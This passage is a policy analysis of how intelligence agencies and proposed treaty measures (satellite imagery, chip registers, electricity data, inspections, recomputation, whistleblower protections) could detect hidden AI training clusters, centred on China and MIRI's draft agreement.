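Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centers in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it was running the equivalent of about 81,000 H100 chips by November 2026.

They began with the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat the building has to remove. The campus has three zones of almost identical three-story buildings. One zone has few cooling towers, so they concluded that it probably holds no powerful AI chips. In the other two zones, they counted the cooling units on four finished buildings and estimated that these could support 286 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment. Three of the four buildings seemed to be running. One image showed water vapor above a cooling tower, and another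 showed colored "ghosts" on the fans, which appear when the blades are moving.

Satellite images don't show the chips themselves. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months earlier, mostly the Ascend 910C, which has about three quarters of an H100's performance. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also assumes that the racks are about 76% full, the reported rate for the district. Each step adds uncertainty, and the 90% confidence interval for the total runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. That range is narrow enough to show that the site is far smaller than SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which had about 14 times as much capacity, but it would be too wide to show whether Huawei was respecting a cap of 100,000.

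The images give plenty of warning of new buildings, but no such warning of a training run in a finished building. Workers began clearing the land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first AI building was running by June 2025, about 20 months later.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, product specifications suggest that the true capacity of a cooling unit could be double or half the cooling model's estimate. Where Epoch could compare the model with other evidence, such as a known number of chips, the results were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. This range makes the model look a little more accurate than it is, because Epoch had adjusted it using the same reference data. Analysts can also misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch's researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. They recognized that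 this was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they might not have noticed a smaller error.

Images can also be used to check a company's claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives an example from the United Arab Emirates, where the company Khazna announced on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures of its new data center in Ajman were complete. An image from April 3 showed that the foundations were unfinished, and the steel was still nearing completion in August. In Memphis, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus data center, but photographs taken from an airplane in spring 2025 showed 35. In both cases, the images were revealing because they could be compared with a specific claim or limit already on record.

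### Finding a site that nobody has announced

Horinger was never a secret; its construction began with an official ceremony. Epoch AI learns of most data centers from company announcements, news reports, existing databases and social media, then studies them in images. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with those at a known Amazon site in Indiana. A government hiding a cluster would try to prevent the news report that starts such a search. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite photographs poorly suited to finding data centers without a lead, because even very large ones can look like other industrial buildings.

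Outsiders have located much more of the world's AI computing power than they had a year or two ago. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten, writing in July 2026, use an Epoch AI figure of 15% of leading AI chips at known sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, its database covered 44% of global AI computing capacity, at 86 sites, by September 2026. The database has since grown to at least 96 sites, and Epoch estimated its coverage at 46% on December 3, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

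These figures don't all measure quite the same thing, but the increase is too large to be explained by those differences. Much of the capacity missing from the earlier counts was in ordinary data centers that nobody had yet catalogued. The same is probably true of much of the 54% still missing, so it would be a mistake to treat that share as hidden.

Coverage of China is much worse. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart based on Epoch's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites were Chinese. It attributes this to the limits of open sources rather than to where companies are building. American local governments often publish building and air-quality permits, which can list the number and size of a data center's backup generators and sometimes include blueprints. Researchers have found much less such material for China.

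China can therefore learn more from open sources about American data centers than the United States can about Chinese ones. If both countries declared their sites, the United States would probably gain more new information. This gives the United States a reason to want such an agreement and China a reason to ask for something in return. American spying may already have narrowed the gap in what each country knows, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

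### Counting chips instead of buildings

Analysts can also start from the chips. A handful of companies design nearly all the leading AI chips, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains how the group estimates chip sales from earnings reports, other company disclosures, industry analysts and the press. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses similar sources to work out who bought the chips.

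Koopmanschap and Barten report that this method traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a particular company. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese buyers that the data does not name individually, and 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. They think further work could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, and they treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. This limit rules out very little, since a cluster of a million chips would rival the largest data centers in the world.

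The count's Chinese total also leaves out the smuggled chips discussed earlier, which an intelligence agency would most want to know about. Customs records don't help much in finding these, because smugglers lie about what they are shipping and where it is going.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal who uses it, either. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented most of their computing power from cloud companies, and a Chinese developer can rent chips abroad. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates chip use by five of the leading developers. A secret government project would not appear on such a list unless someone already suspected it existed.

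### The 10-megawatt limit

Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest data center that outsiders can find at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody has tried to hide it. They base this mainly on cooling equipment, which looks less unusual at smaller sites.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | Rarely on a building this small (about 2,000 square meters) |
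| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a 12-meter container | 43% of US commercial buildings |

In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of cooling towers beside a small building stands out.

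The evidence for the 10 MW figure comes from one small test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program for recognizing data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program recognized every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample apparently contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's limit could be anywhere in that range.

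A perfect score above 10 MW is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the program had recognized 20 out of 20 large sites, for example, it could still be missing about one in seven, because a program with that miss rate would get a perfect score about 5% of the time. A national search also needs a very low rate of false alarms, because a program that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would produce 1,000 false alarms for every million buildings examined.

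Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single public analysis. They add that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research doesn't reflect.

The limit also depends on how efficient the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, which fits Nvidia's H100 servers. Epoch's figures for Horinger, which uses Huawei chips, are 170 MW for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, a 10 MW site would have only about 4,800 H100-equivalents. Less efficient chips need more power and cooling for the same amount of computing, so American export controls may have made Chinese clusters easier to find, though a cluster of smuggled Nvidia chips would be easier to hide than one of Huawei chips.

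### Which methods need the other side's consent

Koopmanschap and Barten also sort detection methods by what a state needs in order to use them. They class satellite surveillance as unilateral because it requires no cooperation from the country being watched. Aircraft and drones can take more detailed pictures, including from the side, but they need access to the country's airspace, which a government hiding a large cluster would be the least likely to grant.

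An intelligence agency needs the cooperation of electricity companies to get power records, unless a spy can steal them. Even then, the records may not reveal an AI cluster, because a steady 10 MW load could also be a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. US officials have identified 137 such mines, some of them using up to 500 MW. An operator can also keep a cluster out of the records by generating its own electricity.

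Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals have to be close to the building. They might confirm a suspicion about an underground site, but nobody could search a country with them. Some of the evidence from sales records, building permits, job data and informers is public, and some depends on a foreign government or an employee willing to take a risk.

Satellites are the main tool for searching a whole country without its consent, but the signs they look for disappear for facilities below about 10 MW.

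### Sites that somebody is trying to hide

Deliberate concealment makes data centers of every size harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They base this on judgment rather than measurement, and say concealment needs more research. In Clymer's test, the program searched for data centers whose owners had no reason to disguise them.

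Some ordinary data centers are already hard to assess from above. Epoch AI says that Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. It expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space. Clusters can also be built under water. The Washington Times (2025) reported on an investigation by the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project into a subsea computing center at Hainan, the first underwater AI facility in China. The center would have no rooftop cooling towers visible to satellites, but investigators were still able to report that it was supporting AI assistants based on DeepSeek's models.

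The earlier probability calculations assumed that intelligence alone might find anywhere from 20% to 80% of hidden clusters. The range is wide partly because larger clusters are easier to find. The chance of finding a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is probably near 80%, while the chance of finding one with 1,000 could be well below 20%.

### How much training fits below the limit

Whether a blind spot below 10 MW matters depends on what an agreement forbids. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examine would ban any training run above a certain number of calculations. One sets the limit at 10^24, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27.

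A hidden cluster would reach a given limit after

time = limit / (number of H100-equivalents × calculations per second × share of capacity in use)

Epoch AI rates an H100 at about 2 × 10^15 calculations per second in the 8-bit format that most leading developers use for training. If the cluster uses 40% of that capacity, which is an assumption, the times are as follows:

| Hidden cluster | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^27 |
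|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 15 days | 5 months | 40 years |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1.5 days | 15 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 3.5 hours | 1.5 days | 5 months |

National intelligence may be nearly enough for a training limit of 10^27 FLOP. A violator would have to run a very large hidden site for months, or a smaller one for years, giving the other side time to find it. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a cluster that satellites would probably miss could finish a forbidden run in a few days. The draft treaty with that limit, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would also require monitoring of any group of chips larger than 16 H100s, and nobody could find a group that small from space.

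Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, so the limit would have to be lowered over time to keep covering the same dangers. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of an agreement into three tasks: checking chips already under supervision, tracking newly made chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as limits are lowered, because smaller facilities leave fewer signs. The other two tasks depend much less on facility size, but they require access to factories and data centers that a state relying on intelligence alone would not have.

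### Insiders and intercepts

The same chips can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, and the building looks the same from above. In September 2026 TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek intended to use the chips to run its models for customers and had no current plans to train on them. All of this came from unnamed people familiar with the project. Satellite images could confirm that the building exists and help estimate its size, but they could not show whether DeepSeek keeps to that plan.

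A single insider can sometimes reveal more than years of photographs. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed the company's computing infrastructure, how it trains its models and how it sees Huawei's hardware. But outsiders then have to decide how much of it to believe, as an intelligence agency with a well-placed informer would. The analysis considers, for instance, whether the Chinese company Meituan could really have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips, as it claimed.

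A bigger secret project needs more people, and each of them might talk. Suppose every employee has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing the project each year. With 100 employees, the chance that at least one does is about 10%, and with 1,000 employees it is 63%. The rate is invented, and real employees don't act independently. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* makes this argument about a rival that scatters its chips among tens of thousands of small sites to avoid detection by satellite. Technicians would have to visit every site, and the organizers could never be sure that all of them would keep quiet. But part of MIRI's argument depends on a treaty that protects and rewards whistleblowers. Without one, a Chinese technician would have to contact a foreign spy service and risk a charge of treason.

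Koopmanschap and Barten expect that watching a cluster's internet traffic would reveal little. During training, the heavy traffic passes between chips inside the building, and an operator can disconnect the cluster from outside networks. But an intelligence agency might learn a good deal from the emails of the people who work there, or from the computers of the companies that supply it.

Public descriptions of such methods mostly concern China's spying on the United States. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that cyber operations are one of many tools China uses to acquire American technology. China also buys compiled data from commercial vendors, collects data in transit around the world, and uses its position in markets such as drones and self-driving cars to extend its sensor coverage. American agencies presumably use some comparable methods, but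 they don't publish the results.

### Testing a rival's released models

Satellites and chip counts measure an AI program's inputs, but the best public evidence of its output is the models themselves. Chinese developers have released many *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, so foreign governments can test them directly.

The US government does this through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading models. It had also tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and reported that it was weaker than leading American models at cyber and software tasks, though better than earlier open-weight models. Moonshot released a later model, Kimi K3, on July 16, 2026. British and American officials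 tested its hacking abilities while Moonshot was still preparing to publish the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that these abilities were significantly below those of the most recent leading models.

These tests show far more about a rival's abilities than satellite images do, but their publishers are not neutral. When NIST released its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates". Benchmark scores are still harder to distort than intelligence estimates, because other people can download the same model and repeat the test.

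The tests also don't cover models that a company keeps to itself. The eight-month gap is between released models, and it equals the real gap only if developers in both countries hold their models back for the same length of time. If American companies wait four months before release and Chinese companies wait one, the real gap is 11 months. If those delays are reversed, it is five months. A Chinese model built for the military and never released would not be included in the comparison.

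American intelligence agencies have said little in public about how well they understand Chinese AI. The evaluations don't show this either, because they assess what China has published rather than what the agencies have found out.

### Whether the baseline will last

Much of what outsiders know depends on companies continuing to publish. OpenAI described the architecture, data and training of GPT-3 in detail in 2020, and Google published its research on how to scale up training in 2022. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls such openness the industry's historical norm and urges companies to return to it. Researchers in general are still publishing. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts how often papers name the AI chips they used, and projects a total of 49,339 for 2026, up 10.7% on the year before. But that count covers the whole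 field, so it could keep rising even if the few companies closest to the frontier published nothing.

Chinese model releases could end faster. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers how Beijing might respond to a Chinese model with dangerous hacking abilities. In one scenario, the government reviews every stronger model before release. In another, it directs the most advanced models to selected organizations instead of the public. These are thought experiments, not reports of policy, but they show that a government could have ordinary safety reasons for closing off what is now one of the best sources on its AI program. A sudden end to releases would therefore not be clear evidence of a secret project.

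Other parts of the baseline are improving. The largest data centers are becoming easier to see, because the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every seven months, according to Epoch AI. Sensors are also improving: HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, measures heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, which the Federation of American Scientists says might help show whether a building is running. Epoch AI already uses AI to search government databases for permits, which once took people much longer. The Federation describes automatic detection of data centers in satellite images as still mostly conceptual, since it would need a large set of training images and a reliable way to tell data centers from factories. An intelligence agency is better placed than a nonprofit to supply both.

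Better sensors would not make up for the loss of published research and released models, because the United States could have an accurate count of China's data centers and still know very little about what Chinese models can do. Beijing could cause that loss with a single licensing rule, and American agencies might then need years to recruit informers who could replace the missing information.

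## What declarations, inspections and shared data would add for AI

National intelligence agencies have two big gaps in their view of a rival's AI program. They struggle to find small sites, and they can rarely tell what the chips at a known site are doing. Most measures that researchers propose for an AI agreement address only one of these gaps.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker and four co-authors, describes six "layers" of evidence. Three rely on hardware: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, which the paper treats as part of the system. It calls the layers largely independent and argues that a full version of any one could verify compliance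 alone. That seems too hopeful for a hidden cluster built from chips that a government held back before signing. Those chips would have no monitoring devices, so the hardware layers would probably all miss them.

### Declaring chips and data centers

The most detailed proposal for a declaration comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt work on superintelligence. Under its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, each country would have 120 days to submit a register of every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents. The register would list each group's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available and how they are connected. Countries would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

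For a large data center, such a register would provide an exact figure in place of a satellite estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two. It would add more for sites below about 10 MW, which satellites mostly miss. The notices would also help intelligence agencies aim their satellites, as New START's notifications did.

A register contains only what its author chose to declare. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations brief by scientific advisers, cautions that self-reporting by AI developers does not replace external oversight. Even an honest register could be incomplete for a long time. MIRI's treaty text requires a full register within 120 days, but its timetable allows two years to find all groups of 16 to 100 chips. A small cluster missing from the register in the first year would therefore be weak evidence of cheating, and a cheating government could claim that it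 had not found the cluster yet.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that a registry of chips and their owners could be ready in less than a year. They recommend tracking chips rather than data centers, because a violator could split a training run among many sites. In their illustration, twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could do the work of a 100,000-chip cluster at perhaps 30% extra cost. Each site would need about 6 MW, so it would be easy to overlook. Most data centers also have nothing to do with AI, and some handle government secrets, so a rule covering all of them would cause a lot of friction and provide little information.

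The United States could learn some of this without a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. The US Commerce Department, exporters or accredited auditors could carry out these checks, starting within about a year. If the US government made them a condition of sale, a register would add less to what the government knew about exported American chips. The register would then be useful to it mainly for information about Chinese-made chips and American chips that had disappeared.

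### Checking the register against producers' records

Chipmakers' records of what they have produced can reveal chips missing from a register. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 plants make cutting-edge AI chips. Under MIRI's draft, monitors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data center. The draft would also cover production of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts.

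The earlier count of AI chips shows how much this could add. About 4.5 million of the 20.2 million chips could not be assigned to a particular company using open sources. Suppose the United States and China both submit registers, and every chipmaker hands over its chips' serial numbers and the name of each first buyer. Every figure below except the first is assumed or follows from an assumption.

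| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Not assigned to a particular company by open sources | 4.5 million |
| Declared, with serial numbers that match producers' records | 3.6 million |
| Scrapped, or in groups too small to declare, according to purchase records | 0.5 million |
| In producers' records but otherwise missing | 0.4 million |
| Never recorded by any producer (not part of the 4.5 million) | 0.1 million |

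The check would reduce the unexplained part of the 4.5 million by about 90%. Before the agreement, investigators had only a total, obtained by subtracting one estimate from another. Now they would have a serial number and a first buyer to question for each of the 400,000 chips still missing. If inspectors later found one of those chips in an undeclared building with more than 16 others, it would be evidence of a violation, much like the untagged missile in Fetter and Garwin's scheme.

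Many of the missing chips would probably have been smuggled. MIRI's draft estimates that between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips have already been smuggled into China. Producers' records would include these chips, because Nvidia sold them legally to somebody, but would not show where the chips went next. China might also be reluctant to declare them, since that could expose the smuggling routes. An amnesty for smuggled chips would therefore make the register more complete, although Washington might find it hard to accept.

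Such an agreement might at first make the problem look worse, because governments could learn of more missing chips. Open sources assigned the other 15.7 million chips to the companies that bought them, but some of those companies may have passed them on to smugglers. If 2% of these chips were also missing, the list would grow by another 314,000.

Suppose a Chinese factory makes a million chips and reports 900,000. The register would match the factory's records, and the other side might conclude that every Chinese chip was accounted for. The 100,000 unrecorded chips would be the most dangerous ones. If each had three quarters of an H100's performance, like Huawei's Ascend 910C, and all of them worked in one cluster, they could reach MIRI's training limit of 10^24 operations in about five hours. To find them, monitors would have to be inside the factory or count its supplies of memory and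 other parts.

A government could also declare false locations for its chips, which inspectors can test for by sampling. If 1% of the 3.6 million declared chips were not at their declared locations, checking a random sample of 300 entries would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one. But inspectors have to be able to sample from every site. If the false entries were all for military data centers that inspectors couldn't enter, sampling elsewhere would not find them.

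The two governments would each depend on the other's police and customs officers to find privately owned chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and they warn that legal and commercial obstacles may arise before technical ones.

### Routine and challenge inspections

With today's technology, inspectors could visit declared data centers and count the chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest inspectors check a random sample, then leave cameras behind to make sure the chips stay where they are. The IAEA already runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities, according to MIRI's draft.

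According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. A visit that finds nothing wrong therefore confirms the chip count but gives almost no information about forbidden training. Ministers could easily read too much into such a visit, as Susan Rice did with the inspections in Syria.

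Chips that report their own location could replace some visits. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can make another device answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that chips secure enough to resist a determined government were at least two years away.

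A *challenge inspection* is a visit to a site that one side suspects and the other hasn't declared. It is the main way an agreement could turn an intelligence tip about a hidden cluster into proof. Under MIRI's draft, the inspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a formal decision, and officials could watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. An operator could delete logs in that time but could hardly remove 10,000 chips unnoticed, and the chips' presence alone would break the rules.

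The draft has a serious weakness because the United States and China could each veto an inspection of itself. An Executive Council has to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and they would be its only initial members. The other side would still learn something from a veto, but probably not much, because an honest government might also refuse to let foreigners into a military site. If honest governments blocked 30% of requests and cheating ones blocked 90% (invented numbers), a side that put the chance of cheating at 10% before a veto should raise it to only 25% afterward.

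The draft also caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any country. Twenty might be enough if intelligence agencies supplied good tips, but would be far too few to search a country without them.

### Electricity data

Electricity meter readings could narrow that search. Parshall calculates that 16 H100 chips, the largest group that MIRI's draft would leave undeclared, draw about 16 kW with their servers and about 26 kW with cooling as well. The higher figure is as much as 20 American households use.

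A site of this size on its own electricity meter would stand out because it would run day and night. The average load of a typical business is about half of its peak, whereas a training site's average would be close to its peak. In Parshall's sample of 796 buildings with an average load above 50 kW, only six had an average that was usually more than 90% of the peak. An operator could imitate a normal business by switching the chips off at night, but would then need about twice as many chips for the same training run.

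A violator could instead put the chips behind the meter of a larger electricity user, such as a factory. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the chips, since a bigger increase would be noticeable. About 235,000 American sites could then hide a 16-chip group. A training run of 10^26 operations, finished within two years, would need about 130 such groups. If inspectors visit *n* possible hosts at random, the chance that they miss every group is roughly

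(1 − 130/235,000)^*n*

The chance that inspectors find none of the sites falls to 5% after about 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year. A smaller run is harder to catch because it uses fewer sites. A run of 10^25 operations would need only 13 groups, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year to have the same chance of finding one. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

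These figures assume that a visit always reveals the chips. If inspectors overlooked them half the time, they would need about twice as many visits. The 95% chance of finding one group is for the full two years, by which time the training run has finished. If visits were spread evenly, the chance after six months would be 53%. MIRI's limit of 10^24 is so low that a single 16-chip group could reach it in about two years, so random visits would be almost useless against that violation.

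MIRI is less optimistic than Parshall about power monitoring. Its draft rates the method as useful for sites with 10,000 chips or more but doesn't rely on it for smaller ones. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the inspector's data. MIRI considers unusually high consumption and power lines visible to satellites, whereas Parshall assumes access to detailed, trustworthy records from the American grid.

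The United States could use this method in China only if China shared equivalent records, and a government running a secret cluster could alter them first. Parshall mostly considers private violators whose own government is looking for them, and leaves out sites that generate electricity off the grid. Some falsification would be detectable, because the power leaving a substation has to match the total on the meters it supplies, apart from small losses. But a government that controls the substation's readings can alter those too. The other side would need its own meters on the grid, which would also reveal much about the country's factories and military bases.

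The method has a track record in ordinary law enforcement. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis farms were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s. The utility, BC Hydro, compared readings from power lines and customers' meters to estimate where the electricity was going, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each farm drew 20 to 40 kW, about the same as a 16-chip site. However, the farmers were hiding from BC Hydro and had no control over its meters.

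### Checking what declared chips are doing

Inspectors at a declared data center could audit its computing time by listing everything the chips did and checking whether enough unexplained time remained for a forbidden training run.

A data center with 10,000 H100 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. A training run that uses 40% of each chip's capacity, as assumed earlier, needs about 350,000 chip-hours to reach 10^24 operations, or just under 5% of that total. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for at least 95% of the center's chip-hours. In a center with 100,000 chips, they would have to account for 99.5%. A larger data center is therefore harder to audit, although it is easier to see from space. Unexplained hours also add up from month to month if they come from the same project.

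Sensors can help to check the list without reading anyone's data. Parshall cites research by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, which found that training a model produces a different rhythm of power use from running a finished one (*inference*). Scher and Thiergart expect such methods to be difficult to use against a government that tries to defeat them, since it could disguise the rhythm. A government could also smooth out its power use for a good reason, so an unclear reading would not prove much.

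Network equipment could limit what chips can do as well as record it. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange updates to the model, while chips answering text questions send much less data outside their own group. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between them. The chips could still serve customers but would be inefficient for a big training run. The method needs physical access and monitoring but no access to the operator's code, so it would expose fewer secrets than most alternatives. Better distributed training methods could make it less effective because they need less communication between groups.

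*Recomputation* gives more direct evidence. The operator records the code, data and intermediate results of each job. Inspectors rerun randomly chosen parts on another computer and compare the results. A match is good evidence that the job ran as declared. This could show whether a cluster was training a new model or serving an existing one, which satellites can't do.

The inspected government needs to know that the second computer won't leak the data, and the inspecting government needs to know that nobody has rigged it to report a match. Scher and Thiergart call shared infrastructure of this kind "a tall order" and think establishing trust in the hardware could take years of joint work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the problem with a way to record all the data that enters and leaves a cluster without relying on a processor that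 both sides trust.

Recomputation could also mislead inspectors. Running the same program twice on AI chips doesn't always give identical results, so inspectors have to allow for small differences, which a violator might exploit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists another unsolved problem, recognizing code and data designed to make a false declaration pass the test. Even a perfect match doesn't show whether the operator has undeclared chips or what they are used for.

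### Interviews and protected whistleblowing

An agreement could make it easier to learn from people who work on a rival's program. MIRI's draft would let American and Chinese officials interview AI researchers and place auditors in high-risk organizations. MIRI estimates that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. For example, if dozens of chip engineers left their jobs without explanation, that could point to a secret project even if no building was visible.

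Researchers may not speak freely, however, because the draft allows the home government to observe the interviews. The stated purpose is to protect against misconduct by foreign officials, but observation would also deter anyone who wanted to report a violation. The other side should therefore expect roughly the same calm, consistent interviews whether or not the country is cheating. Interviews would be more useful for catching contradictions, for example between a technician's account of a data center and its declared chip count.

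Whistleblower protections are meant to make reporting less dangerous. The draft would require every member to ban retaliation, offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and count any mistreatment of them as a violation of the agreement. If protection tripled the one-in-a-thousand yearly chance, assumed earlier, that each employee reveals a secret project, the yearly risk of exposure would rise from 10% to 26% for a project with 100 employees, and from 63% to 95% for one with 1,000. These rates are invented, but they suggest that protection could add a lot to intelligence when a project needs more than a few loyal people.

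Governments could introduce such a program quickly, since it needs no new technology. It might change little inside a Chinese military laboratory, though, where an employee would come forward only if they believed that Beijing would honor the rule or that they could escape. Agencies would also have to guard against false reports, including ones a rival planted to waste inspections or learn what the other side already knew.

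Restricted research may need few chips or none, so people are the main source of evidence about it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that studies of how to verify such restrictions could also help people evade them.

### MIRI's draft and Plan A as complete systems

MIRI's draft combines most of these measures to enforce a halt that could last for decades. Training runs between 10^22 operations and the draft's limit of 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would have supervised access to all the code and data. The draft would not restrict smaller runs. It would also ban more than 10^23 operations of further training on models that predate the agreement, because many of these are already public and nobody can recall them.

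The draft protects intelligence collection more strongly than past arms agreements did. Like the SALT rules, it would bar members from interfering with each other's national technical means or using deliberate concealment, but it defines those means to include cyber and signals intelligence. Read literally, it could stop a country from shutting a rival's hackers out of its data centers, which no government is likely to accept. The protection applies only to activities consistent with international law, and the two governments would probably disagree about which cyber operations qualify.

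The agreement's technical staff would also have to pass everything they learned to both governments unfiltered. American analysts could then compare China's register with their own satellite images and intercepts, and Chinese analysts could do the same with America's. The treaty would therefore weaken intelligence overall only if its negative effects outweighed a large amount of new data. But the same rule would give each country's spies whatever inspectors had learned about its rival's laboratories, which makes the problem of exposed secrets about as severe as it could be.

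Its procedures also look slow compared with the violations they are meant to stop. A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100 chips could finish a forbidden training run in about a day and a half. To compensate, the draft relies partly on deterrence, allowing sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on data centers.

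The other full design is the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026. MIRI cites a rate of progress in algorithms that cuts the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the computing needed would fall by a factor of 243 over the five years, and about 41 chips could do what takes 10,000 today. MIRI would therefore ban research on more efficient training as well as large training runs. A shorter pause depends less on such a ban, but satellites would still become much less useful before it ended.

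MIRI also sketches a gradual route to its agreement. In an early stage, the United States and China would confidentially exchange yearly lists of their most consequential AI systems, along with the locations and capacities of data centers. They would also announce major training runs in advance, but would not yet accept a cap on training. This stage comes closer than anything else in the draft to a pure gain in information, since a government that received a false list would not have slowed its own program because of it.

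### Which measures anyone has tested

Rival states have used several of these measures on weapons, but no test so far has involved one rival checking the other's AI chips under an agreement.

| Measure | Closest test so far | Used between rival states? |
|---|---|---|
| Registers and notices of transfers | New START's missile data | Yes, for nuclear weapons |
| Counting by inspectors | Warhead counts under New START | Yes, for nuclear weapons |
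| Monitoring of production | Inspectors outside American and Soviet missile factories | Yes, for missiles |
| Interviews | Questioning of Iraqi engineers | Yes, but imposed on a defeated country |
| Electricity data | BC Hydro's search for stolen power | No |
| Network recording and recomputation | Company pilots on racks of AI chips | No |

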